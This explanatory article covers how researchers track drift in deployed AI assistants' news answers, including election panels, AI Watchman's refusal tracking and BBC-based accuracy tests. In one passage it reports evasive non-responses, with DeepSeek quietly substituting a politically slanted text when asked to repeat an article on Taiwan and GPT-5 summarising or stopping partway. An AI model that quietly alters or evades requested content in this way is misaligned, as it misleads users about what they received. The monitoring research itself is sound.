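# Tracking how deployed AI assistants answer questions about fast-moving news

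## What shapes an assistant's answer about the news, and why it changes

An AI assistant is a product such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, roughly a word at a time. The company that runs the product adds standing instructions, safety filters, a search tool and often a store of facts about the user. The answer to the same question about current events can differ from month to month because of changes in the world or in the product. *Longitudinal monitoring* means repeatedly asking an assistant questions on a schedule and keeping a dated record of the answers. Researchers use it to find out what answers people were getting at a given time and to detect *drift*, any lasting change in the answers to the same question.

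### How many people ask

Most people still do not get news from AI assistants. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on fieldwork from January and February 2026, 10% of respondents worldwide used a chatbot for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents named AI as their main source of news. Tobitt (2026), summarising the survey for the trade paper Press Gazette, noted that the British and American figures had not changed over the year.

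The share of US adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures in RIA Novosti's *Опрос* (2026). These figures probably come from the survey of 5,166 adults that *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) dates to the last week of August. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports similar results from a July poll of 1,690 adults, with 4% answering "often" and 15% "sometimes". *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI for news at least occasionally. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap, since Pew's own figure rises to 35% when people who answered "rarely" are counted as users.

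Many more people see AI answers in search engines than use AI directly for news. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports a survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the previous week, while 9% across six countries used AI directly for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Of those who used it for news, 72% trusted the answers. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults said they were doing so as of October.

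### One question, from the keyboard to the answer

In January 2026, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries with questions like "Who is running for governor of Arizona?" At least nine people had declared by then, and filings were still open. Every written answer about that race omitted at least one declared candidate.

Before the model receives the voter's question, the product adds a *system prompt*, which contains the provider's standing instructions on matters such as tone and the treatment of political subjects, and usually gives the current date. The model processes the system prompt and the question as one text, so a provider that edits a sentence of the prompt can change the answers every user gets the same day, without retraining the model.

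Filters check both the questions sent to the model and the answers it produces. Programs such as Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails look for harmful requests or misuse, and they can rewrite a question or block it. Metaxa and Engler point out that two services advertising the same model may behave differently because their filters differ. For a time, Google restricted Gemini's responses about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Under a restriction like that, an assistant may refuse to answer the Arizona question no matter how much the model has learned about the candidates.

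An assistant either searches the web or answers from what its model learned in training. Depending on the product, the model starts the search, the provider's rules trigger it, or the user presses a button. Without a search, an answer about last night's events can sound confident but be out of date. The provider's rules also determine whether a written answer appears at all. According to the Reuters Institute, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, do not appear for some breaking-news queries, and readers see a row of news stories instead.

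A rule of this sort changed while States United was collecting data. On or around 2 February 2026, Google AI began to return only a list of links for many election queries. Answers had averaged 224.5 words in late January, and the new ones had nine. Written summaries came back on some later days, including 10 to 12 February, and then disappeared again. Spot checks on other subjects produced summaries throughout. When the researchers asked Google AI for the reason, its explanation mentioned both accuracy and making search more monetizable. That explanation is weak evidence, because a language model has no special access to the motives of the company that runs it.

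If a search does run, the software turns the question into a query, searches an index (a catalogue of pages that a crawler has already copied) and passes text from a few of the results to the model. This step is called *retrieval*, and many errors in news answers start here. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou put 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports to six chatbots between 9 and 22 February 2026. They had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant page, and in 32.7% it had answered from a page on the same theme with different facts. One question, for example, asked for the share of Indians in the world's merchant marine workforce. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and it answered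 10%. When the chatbots found the right page, they almost always extracted the right answer. All six models belong to generations that providers have since replaced.

Legal restrictions partly determine which pages an assistant can find. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened to sue companies that copy its site without permission. In the Stanford HAI test, 28.5% of Grok 4's answers cited the BBC, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Suzgun and Zou think compliance with such restrictions explains much of the difference. If they are right, a new licence or block could suddenly change many answers without any change to the models.

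The model combines search results with what it learned in training. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) describes two stages of training. *Pre-training* gives a model its abilities, takes months of computation for the largest models, and is too expensive to repeat for an existing model. *Fine-tuning* comes afterwards and costs far less. It happens regularly and heavily affects behaviour, such as which requests the model turns down. The training text ends at some date, the *training cutoff*, and without retrieval the model has no information about later events. A model with a cutoff in mid-2025 might list Arizona's early candidates and omit everyone who declared afterwards.

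A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name in OpenAI's programming interface (API) that OpenAI can point to an updated version. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes their work.

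Memory makes the answer depend on who is asking. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and others followed. A stored note that the user lives in Phoenix, or likes short answers, can influence the reply. States United tried to measure a similar effect by querying Google AI from an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. All 79 answers from that account came after the switch to link lists, so the account's effect is hard to separate from that of the new format.

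Last comes chance. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

The temperature, *T*, sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at *T* = 1, then at *T* = 0.1 the less likely one comes up about once in 4,800 draws. At ordinary settings it comes up often, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

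These parts have different owners and change on different timetables:

| Part | Who can change it | How often | Whether outsiders hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The provider, or a company building on its model | At any time | Inconsistently |
| Filters | The same companies | At any time | Often the only sign is a change in refusals |
| Decision to search | The provider; the user, where there is a search button | With model updates or new rules | Seldom in any detail |
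| Search index | The search company; publishers, by blocking or licensing | Continuously | Some blocks and licences are public, ranking changes mostly not |
| Pages returned | Anyone who publishes or edits a page | From minute to minute | Only if somebody saved the earlier page |
| Training knowledge and cutoff | The provider | With each new model; fine-tuning in between | New models usually, smaller adjustments not always |
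| Memory of the user | The user, by chatting; the provider, by redesign | With each conversation | The user may see part of it, researchers do not |
| Random sampling | The provider sets the temperature; nobody chooses the draw | Every answer | Some APIs expose the setting, consumer apps generally do not |

### Why a single test goes out of date

Outsiders usually study such systems by *audit*. They send controlled questions, often many times, and work out the system's behaviour from its answers, without inside access. An audit generally describes only the period it covers. Suzgun and Zou's test ran for two weeks in February 2026, so its results don't show how the same products performed in June.

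Metaxa and Engler, of the University of Pennsylvania, want researchers to go further and build systems that question assistants daily or weekly on a wide range of topics and keep everything. Their model is the long-running panel survey, in which social scientists return to the same people for years to study schooling, family finances or work. They run one such system, AI Watchman, so they are arguing for their own line of research. They base their case on four properties of the answers, which they summarize with the mnemonic DEEP.

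Answers are *dynamic*, varying by chance, with the web pages a search finds, and with adjustments a provider may never announce. They are *ephemeral*, because an AI Overview disappears when the user closes the page and a logged-out ChatGPT conversation is also lost, while the provider holds a subscriber's history. They are *embedded*, because the model works inside a larger product, and the version on a phone may be smaller and weaker than the one in a data centre. They are also *personalized* through memory and settings.

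These four properties are not equally strong reasons to test repeatedly. Answers change and then disappear, which is a direct reason to ask repeatedly and save the results. They are also embedded and personalized, which is a reason to test the real product from several accounts and devices, but a careful one-off audit can do that too. Embedding and personalization support repeated testing mainly because each adds a layer that can change without notice.

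The point about disappearance is stronger than it may look. Suppose a historian in 2028 wants to know how ChatGPT answered the Arizona question on 15 January 2026, and nobody kept the answer. To rerun the question the historian would need:

- the January model, which OpenAI may have withdrawn;
- the system prompt and filters of that day, which it may never have published;
- the search index as it then stood, of which outsiders have no copy;
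- the pages as they then read.

A historian working in 2028 may find some of the pages an assistant used in a web archive, but not the ranking that selected them. A surviving dated version of the model, if connected to search, would search the web of 2028. Even if everything were restored, the answer would be a new random sample, so the historian would learn what a user in January might have seen, not what a particular user did see. The provider may hold logs, but they cover only questions that somebody asked. Metaxa and Engler conclude that scholars who later want to study how past answers affected an outcome such as voting will have nothing to work with.

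### The 2023 comparison and its critics

Researchers began tracking ChatGPT over time within months of its release. Tu and colleagues' *ChatLog* (2023), for example, recorded its responses automatically. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention that July. It compared answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed. Chance alone could not account for that change, because when each GPT-3.5 snapshot was run twice on those questions, its answers differed between runs only 2.8% of the time for March and 7.0%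 for June.

Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. In their clearest example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered had dropped from 52% to 10% because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the testing site could not run. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested again for the revised paper, the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

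The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper used only prime numbers, so a model that always replied "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites and found that the March GPT-4 called nearly everything prime and the June one called nearly everything composite, which made them equally bad. The revised paper also includes composites, and the March version still scores 84% on that test. These results can both be right because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and a model can identify those without really testing for primality.

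Neither side denied that the answers had changed. Zou himself told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to call the models better or worse in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a lost ability. The same applies to news, since a model's ability to name the candidates doesn't help a voter if it refuses to answer. As the code result shows, a marking scheme that counts a new format as a wrong answer will show a decline in accuracy that did not happen.

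The software developer Simon Willison, who doubted the decline, thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story (Willison, 2023). Many providers now note changes to their models, which Metaxa and Engler attribute partly to findings of drift in ChatGPT. The 2023 comparison also had two advantages that a study of news answers lacks. OpenAI still offered both snapshots, so Chen and colleagues could question the March model after its successor had come out. The correct answer to whether 17077 is prime also stayed the same between March and June, so a different answer had to come from the model.

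## Asking the same questions for months

A *fixed panel* is a set of questions that researchers repeat unchanged in every round of testing. Since the wording never varies, a different answer must reflect a change in the world, a change in the assistant, or chance. A panel also needs *control questions*, whose right answers do not depend on current events. The prime-number questions served as controls in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions, and "When is the 2024 US presidential election?" can serve as one in an election panel.

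### Twelve models and one campaign

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) built a panel of questions for the American presidential campaign and put it to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. All the models came out before July 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and providers have since replaced them several times.

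The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 wordings, once plainly and 21 times with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". Another 32 items came from existing tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine, for a total of 12,638 prompts. The panel had three groups of questions.

| Group (the study's name for it) | Questions | What should change the answers | Example of the subject |
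|---|---|---|---|
| Stable election questions ("endogenous") | 158 | A change in the model | The debate over healthcare before 2024 |
| Event-following questions ("exogenous") | 415 | A change in the model or in the campaign | Which candidate voters trust on the economy |
| Benchmark items ("baseline") | 32 | A change in the model as a whole, not in its election rules | A school arithmetic problem |

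These totals make the control group look larger than it was. Of the 158 stable questions, 113 were about the models themselves, such as whether a given model tends to give short answers, and the team asked those only once a week. That left 45 stable election questions in the daily run. The team also ran the benchmark items weekly, with eight from each test, so one changed answer moved a test's score by 12.5 percentage points. Of the 415 event-following questions, 274 were requests for forecasts of the vote or of exit polls, and only five were about recent events. The panel is therefore a good record of how models speculated about an election, but it has much less on what they told people who wanted the news.

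Eight of the 12 models had no web access. Perplexity's model searched by itself, and the team created the other three by adding a Google search tool to three of the eight. This split was the best feature of the design. If the answers of a model without search shift the morning after a debate, somebody must have changed the model, its filters or the way the researchers questioned it.

The campaign disrupted the panel almost at once. Joe Biden left the race on 21 July and endorsed Kamala Harris, and on 23 July the team added Harris versions of its candidate questions. It kept the Biden versions unchanged to continue their record, but his withdrawal altered their meaning. For example, a request to predict the exit-poll answers of "those who vote for Joe Biden" now referred to voters who would not exist.

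The near-daily series starts on the day Harris was added to it, so there is no earlier record of her for comparison. Cen and colleagues compared the adjectives that models attached to each candidate before and after her nomination, but the "before" period covered only 23 July to 5 August, when she was already the likely nominee. Biden's scores fell afterwards on almost every adjective, but over the whole period he still scored higher than both Harris and Donald Trump on "collaborative", "diplomatic", "pragmatic" and "principled". The averages combine models that could search with models that could not, so they cannot show whether the news or an update lowered Biden's scores. The team did not present the comparison as evidence of cause.

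### Turning answers into distances

Nobody can read tens of thousands of answers a day, so the team converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small language model called paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 produced 384 numbers for every answer. For each model and question, the team then averaged the embeddings over all *T* days and measured how far each day's answer lay from that average:

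ē = (1/T) Σ e(t)

d(t) = 1 − (e(t) · ē) / (‖e(t)‖ ‖ē‖)

Here e(t) is the embedding of the answer on day *t*, ē is the average, and d(t) is the *cosine distance* between them. The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, which roughly means the texts have nothing in common. The team averaged d(t) over all questions in a category, using only the plain wordings, and plotted the result day by day.

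This measure works on answers of any form and needs no marking scheme, so it is an easy way to detect that answers have changed. It does not show whether they are correct. An answer with the wrong polling date may lie very close to one with the right date, while an apology added to the front of every answer can move the whole line. The size of a distance also means little on its own, and Cen and colleagues warn against comparing the height of one model's line with another's.

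The choice of reference point has a less obvious weakness. The average includes days both before and after a change, so the visible size of a jump depends on its date. Suppose a model switches once, permanently, between two stock answers whose embeddings are 0.2 apart. The study lasted 113 days. If the switch comes on 3 September, after 42 days, the plotted distance drops from 0.082 to 0.028. If it comes on 24 September, after 63 days, the distance rises from 0.040 to 0.064. If it comes on 17 September, halfway through, the average lies midway between the two answers and the line stays almost flat at about 0.051, so a complete change of answer could pass unnoticed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring every answer against the average of an opening period, such as the first two weeks.

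### Three jumps in the autumn of 2024

The plots show several *step changes*, where the answers shift suddenly and stay shifted. Cen and colleagues single out 3 September, 24 September and 2 October.

Only the October step has a known cause. The team had requested GPT-4o by its general name, and between 2 and 3 October OpenAI switched that name from its May version to its August version. No other model shifted at the same time, as one would expect. A later passage in the paper seems to place this step only in the search-enabled GPT-4o, which doesn't quite agree with this account. The case is a useful check on the method because it flagged a change when a real update took place.

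On 3 September, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed, while those of Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The change was clear in the forecasts and exit-poll questions but absent from some other categories, including election procedure. The new answers differed only slightly from the old ones. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by gender and added that Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterward, it apologized first and said that neither Harris nor Trump was a confirmed nominee.

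The team could not explain this step. Two rival companies are unlikely to have made similar changes on the same day, but the researchers used their own software to collect answers from both companies' models. The name of the Perplexity model in the study also changed from one version to another on 3 September, so the team may have edited its collection code that day. This is a guess, which a dated log of every edit to the code would have confirmed or ruled out.

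Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are also puzzling because the team had used *version pinning*, requesting the version dated 20 June 2024 by name so that the provider's default updates would not affect the test. Either something in the questioning changed, or Anthropic changed something that the version name did not cover. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what providers disclose about changes to deployed models, the system a provider documents may not be the one it serves.

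The sudden change on 24 September is also unexplained. When forecasting Harris's exit-poll rating, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been mentioning her "net unfavorable rating", but it now wrote of the challenges she faced in public perception. A day later, when asked how the vote would divide by income, it added that poorer voters might lean Democratic. Cen and colleagues see these changes as signs that the model had become more willing to speculate. The quoted answers could easily differ by chance, so the claim depends on their statement that similar small changes persisted across many questions.

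The step appeared in Claude's answers to the event-following questions but not to the stable ones. Because this Claude had no access to the news, the news could not have caused the step. Yet a researcher with only those two groups would have followed the usual logic of control questions and concluded that the news had changed and the model had not. A provider can change how a model handles candidates and forecasts without changing its answers about election procedure, and control questions about procedure would not reveal that change. Good controls therefore have to resemble the questions they are meant to check. For a panel on candidates, that means questions about candidates in past elections, with the same wording and the same degree of controversy.

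### Noise at temperature zero

The lines were still jagged between the steps. The team had set the temperature to zero, at which the software always takes the most likely token, so a model without search should have given the same answer every day. Gemini 1.0 Pro in particular did not. Asked about recent stories concerning Biden, it wrote one day about the investigation of his son's business dealings, and on a later day about classified documents, his age and inflation. Neither answer followed the campaign. Cen and colleagues do not identify the cause, but rounding probably contributed. Servers process many users' requests together, and the make-up of a batch can alter the last digits of the tokens' scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks.

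Researchers can measure this noise by running a panel twice on the same day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on a panel in which chatbots scored the same list of presidential actions and proposed reforms, with two runs on the same day. Every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. Over 25 days, the scores of Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, which was less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated them from the other chatbots on any one day.

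The same-day runs show that the scores changed from one day to the next by more than chance would explain. They don't show why. The chatbots could search the web, so a new poll could have moved the scores, as could a model update or a different routing of requests. Still, this baseline makes it possible to estimate how large a change must be before it deserves attention. Few trackers report such a threshold. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states how small a change its method can detect.

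### How a word limit spoiled the search results

The search-enabled models were the closest to a real news assistant, but a limit on answer length compromised much of their data. The team told the models to answer in 100 words or fewer and, to save money, cut every answer off after 128 tokens, which is a little under 100 words of ordinary English. The models with the added search tool often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it. These restatements were similar, so their embeddings were too. The search-enabled Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not appear to show the step changes seen in the version without search, and Cen and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff. The search-enabled GPT-4o showed an abrupt change around 11 or 12 October in both its stable and its event-following answers, at about the time more of its answers began to break off early.

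The same limit hid changes in one model and may have created one in another. A tracker can guard against this by recording whether each answer is complete and plotting the share of complete answers as a separate series. This makes it easy to spot a jump that coincides with a jump in cut-off answers.

When the search-enabled models did finish, their answers could follow the campaign. Around 15 September, the search-enabled Gemini gave varying answers about which candidate voters trusted with the economy. At first it hedged and cited polls that favoured Harris, then it named her outright, and at another point it described voters as split. The offline Gemini, which could not look up polls, kept describing an unnamed "Democratic candidate" with 40% support and attributed the figure to "a recent poll".

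### AI Watchman and the frozen encyclopedia

AI Watchman, the tracker that Metaxa helps to run, records which subjects a model refuses to write about and contains no news questions. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each of the 421 topics, they collected up to ten Wikipedia articles and checked by hand that the articles were relevant, which gave them 3,121 different pages. They recorded the exact revision of each page in June 2025 so that later edits could not alter the test, and they machine-translated all the texts into Chinese.

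In each round, the system sends a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by a whole article. The researchers chose this task because it gives them complete control over the content. They know the right output word for word, and no event can change it, so every item is in effect a control question. If a model repeats the article on medical abortion in August but declines in September, the article did not cause the change.

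The system also has to recognize refusals. Some are error codes, which are easy to count. For the rest, Dai and colleagues read the openings of each model's answers in its first round and listed phrases that signal a refusal, such as "I can't repeat" or "I'm sorry, but". Software counts any later answer that contains one of these phrases as a refusal. The list caught every refusal in the round it was compiled from, but the team needed an almost entirely new one when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. If a model's refusal phrases had changed without notice between two rounds, its measured refusal rate would have fallen even if it had repeated no more articles than before.

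The phrase lists also miss politer *non-responses*, which avoid a request without openly declining it. GPT-5 might offer a summary instead of the text, or start to repeat the article and stop partway. DeepSeek, when told to repeat an article about Taiwan, produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues describe these cases but leave them out of the refusal rate. Since the correct output is identical to the input, software could catch all these evasions without a phrase list by comparing the two and reporting how much of the article the output reproduces.

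The results below come from the summer and early autumn of 2025. The moderation endpoint is a separate OpenAI filter that labels text as harmful and does not generate answers.

| System | Refusals, all topics | Refusals, sensitive topics in China | Pages refused in some rounds but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
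| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

DeepSeek refused much the same pages every time, and only three or seven of them ever changed status, so 20 more refusals in one round would have been a clear sign of a new rule. GPT-4.1 was far less steady. The number of pages that changed status was almost as large as the number it refused in a complete round, which was 183 in late August and 194 at the start of September. A shift of a few pages in its refusals therefore means little. The endpoint's 92 changeable pages are probably a special case, because its record starts with an older version, dated July 2024, that flagged 12 items, while the next version flagged about 90 in every full round.

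Dai and colleagues read GPT-5's lower refusal rate as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that the model refuses less. That conclusion depends on whether refusals that cite length are counted. GPT-4.1 often declined articles as too long, and from 15 August the system cut such texts to 19,000 characters and tried again. Even so, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. If those shares apply to the rates in the table, refusals for other reasons were nearly equal, at about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. But length may not be the real reason for the refusals that cite it. GPT-4.1 declined an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as impractically long, although it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Since either reading could be right, a tracker should plot length refusals separately so that readers can choose.

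### Did the news change the refusals?

AI Watchman became known for two apparent shifts that coincided with political news. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, during heavy coverage of the war in Gaza and ceasefire talks. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%. On 3 September, the Texas legislature passed a bill against mailing abortion pills. Dai and colleagues say that OpenAI may have been reacting to events, but that they can only speculate.

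The evidence on Israel is thin. A topic has at most ten pages, so a rise from 20% to 60% is a change in a handful of articles, and the system put each article to the model only once per round. The paper lists three rounds for GPT-4.1 in this period, and the round used as the starting point was incomplete, with 2,650 of 3,774 items (there are more items than pages because some pages serve several topics). Seven in ten of the model's refusals cited length, and some of the refusals on Israel may have done so too. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no rise, which is equally consistent with a change confined to GPT-4.1 and with chance.

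The researchers ran an extra test on abortion. After GPT-4.1's refusals had also risen, to 30% in the week of 8 September, they sent it four of the articles 100 times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the task the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the comparison article, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in any earlier round.

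These repeats all date from after the rise, so they cannot show directly how the model behaved in August. They are still evidence of change, because if GPT-4.1 had always refused "Anti-abortion movements" three times in four, it would have had only about a 1 in 64 chance of complying in three consecutive rounds. It is reasonable for Dai and colleagues to conclude that the model probably became more restrictive about abortion.

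The link with Texas is much weaker. The rise that coincided with the vote was in GPT-5 and consisted of two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", with no reported repeats. GPT-5 mentioned dangerous procedural details and medical dosages in its refusals, which suggests a medical-safety rule as much as a political one. Metaxa and Engler report that the rate returned to its earlier level a week later, whereas a deliberate new policy would more likely have lasted. They accept that the data cannot prove a causal link, and in later work they suggest sending each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result.

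A round of questions takes about ten days, and the system dates every answer to the day its batch finished, so an answer dated 2 September may have been given in August. The interval between rounds is also uncertain. The paper gives a biweekly schedule for the models and a weekly one for the moderation endpoint, while Metaxa and Engler describe weekly runs. The completion dates that the paper lists for the models are between 4 and 16 days apart. The dated results on the project's website are therefore a better basis than either description for comparing the series with a calendar of events. With a new round every week or two, and 52 categories for each of five systems, some line will usually be rising while a related story is in the news.

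The task limits what the findings can show about news. The team saved the articles in June, so none of them could mention the Texas vote. A model may also refuse to copy out a long article on abortion but answer "Can a Texas pharmacy post abortion pills?" well, or copy the article and answer the question badly. Other trackers use requests that people might really make. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Meta's platforms, used requests for flyers and poems critical of governments, though these are still quite different from questions about the day's news. It measured how often models refused and found them much less willing to help when the government being criticized restricts free expression.

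### How a panel ages

A fixed panel of questions starts to go out of date on its first day. The Biden questions lost their premise. All the forecasts expired on election night, so Cen and colleagues ended their exit-poll analysis at 5 November, a week before they stopped collecting data.

Control questions age too, though more slowly. Some of GPT-4.1's refusals in AI Watchman included the explanation that an article described events after the model's training data ended. A newer model's training data will cover those events, giving it one less reason to refuse the same article, so the refusal rate will fall even though nobody has relaxed a rule. Publication has a similar effect, because both teams have put their questions or texts online, where providers can collect them as training data for later models. Once every assistant consistently answers a question correctly, that question can still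 reveal a decline but no longer an improvement.

The list of models becomes outdated along with the questions. OpenAI released a preview of its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, in the middle of the campaign, and Cen and colleagues left it out for consistency. Their record remained comparable from July to November but omitted the most important new product of the period.

Researchers who want a panel to last for years need rules for changing it, and they need to set them before they have seen any results. If they drop questions because the answers have become dull, they are left with the questions whose answers vary most, and the measured drift rises through selection alone. These rules would prevent most of the damage:

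- Give every question an end condition when you write it. "Who will win the election?" ends when the result is certified.
- Never edit a question. A new name or date makes a new question with its own record, as with the Harris questions of July 2024.
- Move a question whose premise has failed into a separate group and leave it out of the main figures. The Biden questions were still worth asking, because they showed whether a model knew that he had withdrawn.
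- Replace a small share of the remaining questions at fixed intervals, for instance a tenth every three months, and always within the same subject and question type.
- Keep some questions unpublished. If scores rise on the public ones and not on the private ones, models have probably learned the test.

New questions are seldom exactly as hard as the ones they replace, so the old and new sets should run side by side for a few rounds. The difference between them over that overlap then serves to join the two series:

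linked score(t) = new score(t) + (old average − new average), with both averages taken over the overlap.

If assistants average 80% on the old questions and 72% on the new ones, a later score of 75% on the new set becomes 83% on the old scale. This assumes the eight-point gap stays constant. That assumption fails near the top of the scale, where 95% would become an impossible 103%, and it can fail when a new model is better at one kind of question than another. Publishing the unlinked scores as well is safer.

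Comparisons between two rounds should use only the items that both contain. For example, in mid-August 2025 DeepSeek refused 96 of 3,774 English items (2.54%). The next round broke off after 1,480 items, of which it refused 69 (4.66%). The refusal rate nearly doubled although the number of refusals fell, most likely because sensitive topics made up a larger share of the shortened round.

Even on matched items a stable rate can hide a lot of movement, since one article may drop off the list of refusals as another joins it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, includes a simple statistic for this:

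D(t, t+1) = Pr[g(t, x) ≠ g(t+1, x)]

Here g(t, x) is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, that version *t* of the system gives for question *x*, and D is the share of questions whose outcome type differs between consecutive versions. If a model refuses 50 articles out of 1,000 in both rounds, but only 30 of them are the same, its refusal rate stays at 5%, while D is 4% because 20 articles are no longer refused and 20 others now are. D does not measure changes in what an answer says, so a tracker has to mark correctness separately.

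Marking rules need the same care as questions. When researchers change the list of refusal phrases to suit a new model, they should also run the new list over the stored answers of earlier models, and restate the old figures if they change. When they switch embedding models, they should re-embed the old answers, because distances from two different embedding models are not comparable. Both steps require the full text of every answer.

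Even a well-maintained fixed panel of questions cannot cover events that nobody foresaw when writing it. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of questions and a fresh one. A news tracker has to draw its fresh questions from the day's reporting, and somebody has to establish the right answers while the story is still developing.

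## Writing questions on the day's news and marking the answers

*Fresh questions* are questions that researchers write for each round from that day's or month's reporting. A model cannot have learned the answers in training, but one round's questions may be harder than the previous round's.

### From the day's articles to a score

The February 2026 test that included the question about Indian merchant sailors shows how this can work on a large scale. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. Every day for 14 days, the researchers' software collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then wrote 25 questions a day for each service in the language of the articles, for a total of 2,100. Each question gave the date, asked for a concrete detail and offered five options.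 On 21 February, for example, one question asked why NASA had cut short an earlier launch rehearsal for its Artemis II mission. The right option was a hydrogen leak, and the wrong ones included bad weather and an interrupted flow of helium.

The team instructed the question writer to base wrong options on typical mistakes, such as a number close to the correct one or a figure for a larger group, so that a model could not find the answer by elimination. At about 3 p.m. local time in each region, the software sent the questions to six models simultaneously through the providers' APIs, with each provider's own search tool turned on.

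| Correct answers, 9–22 February 2026 | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 82.0% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
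| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 54.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 69.0% |

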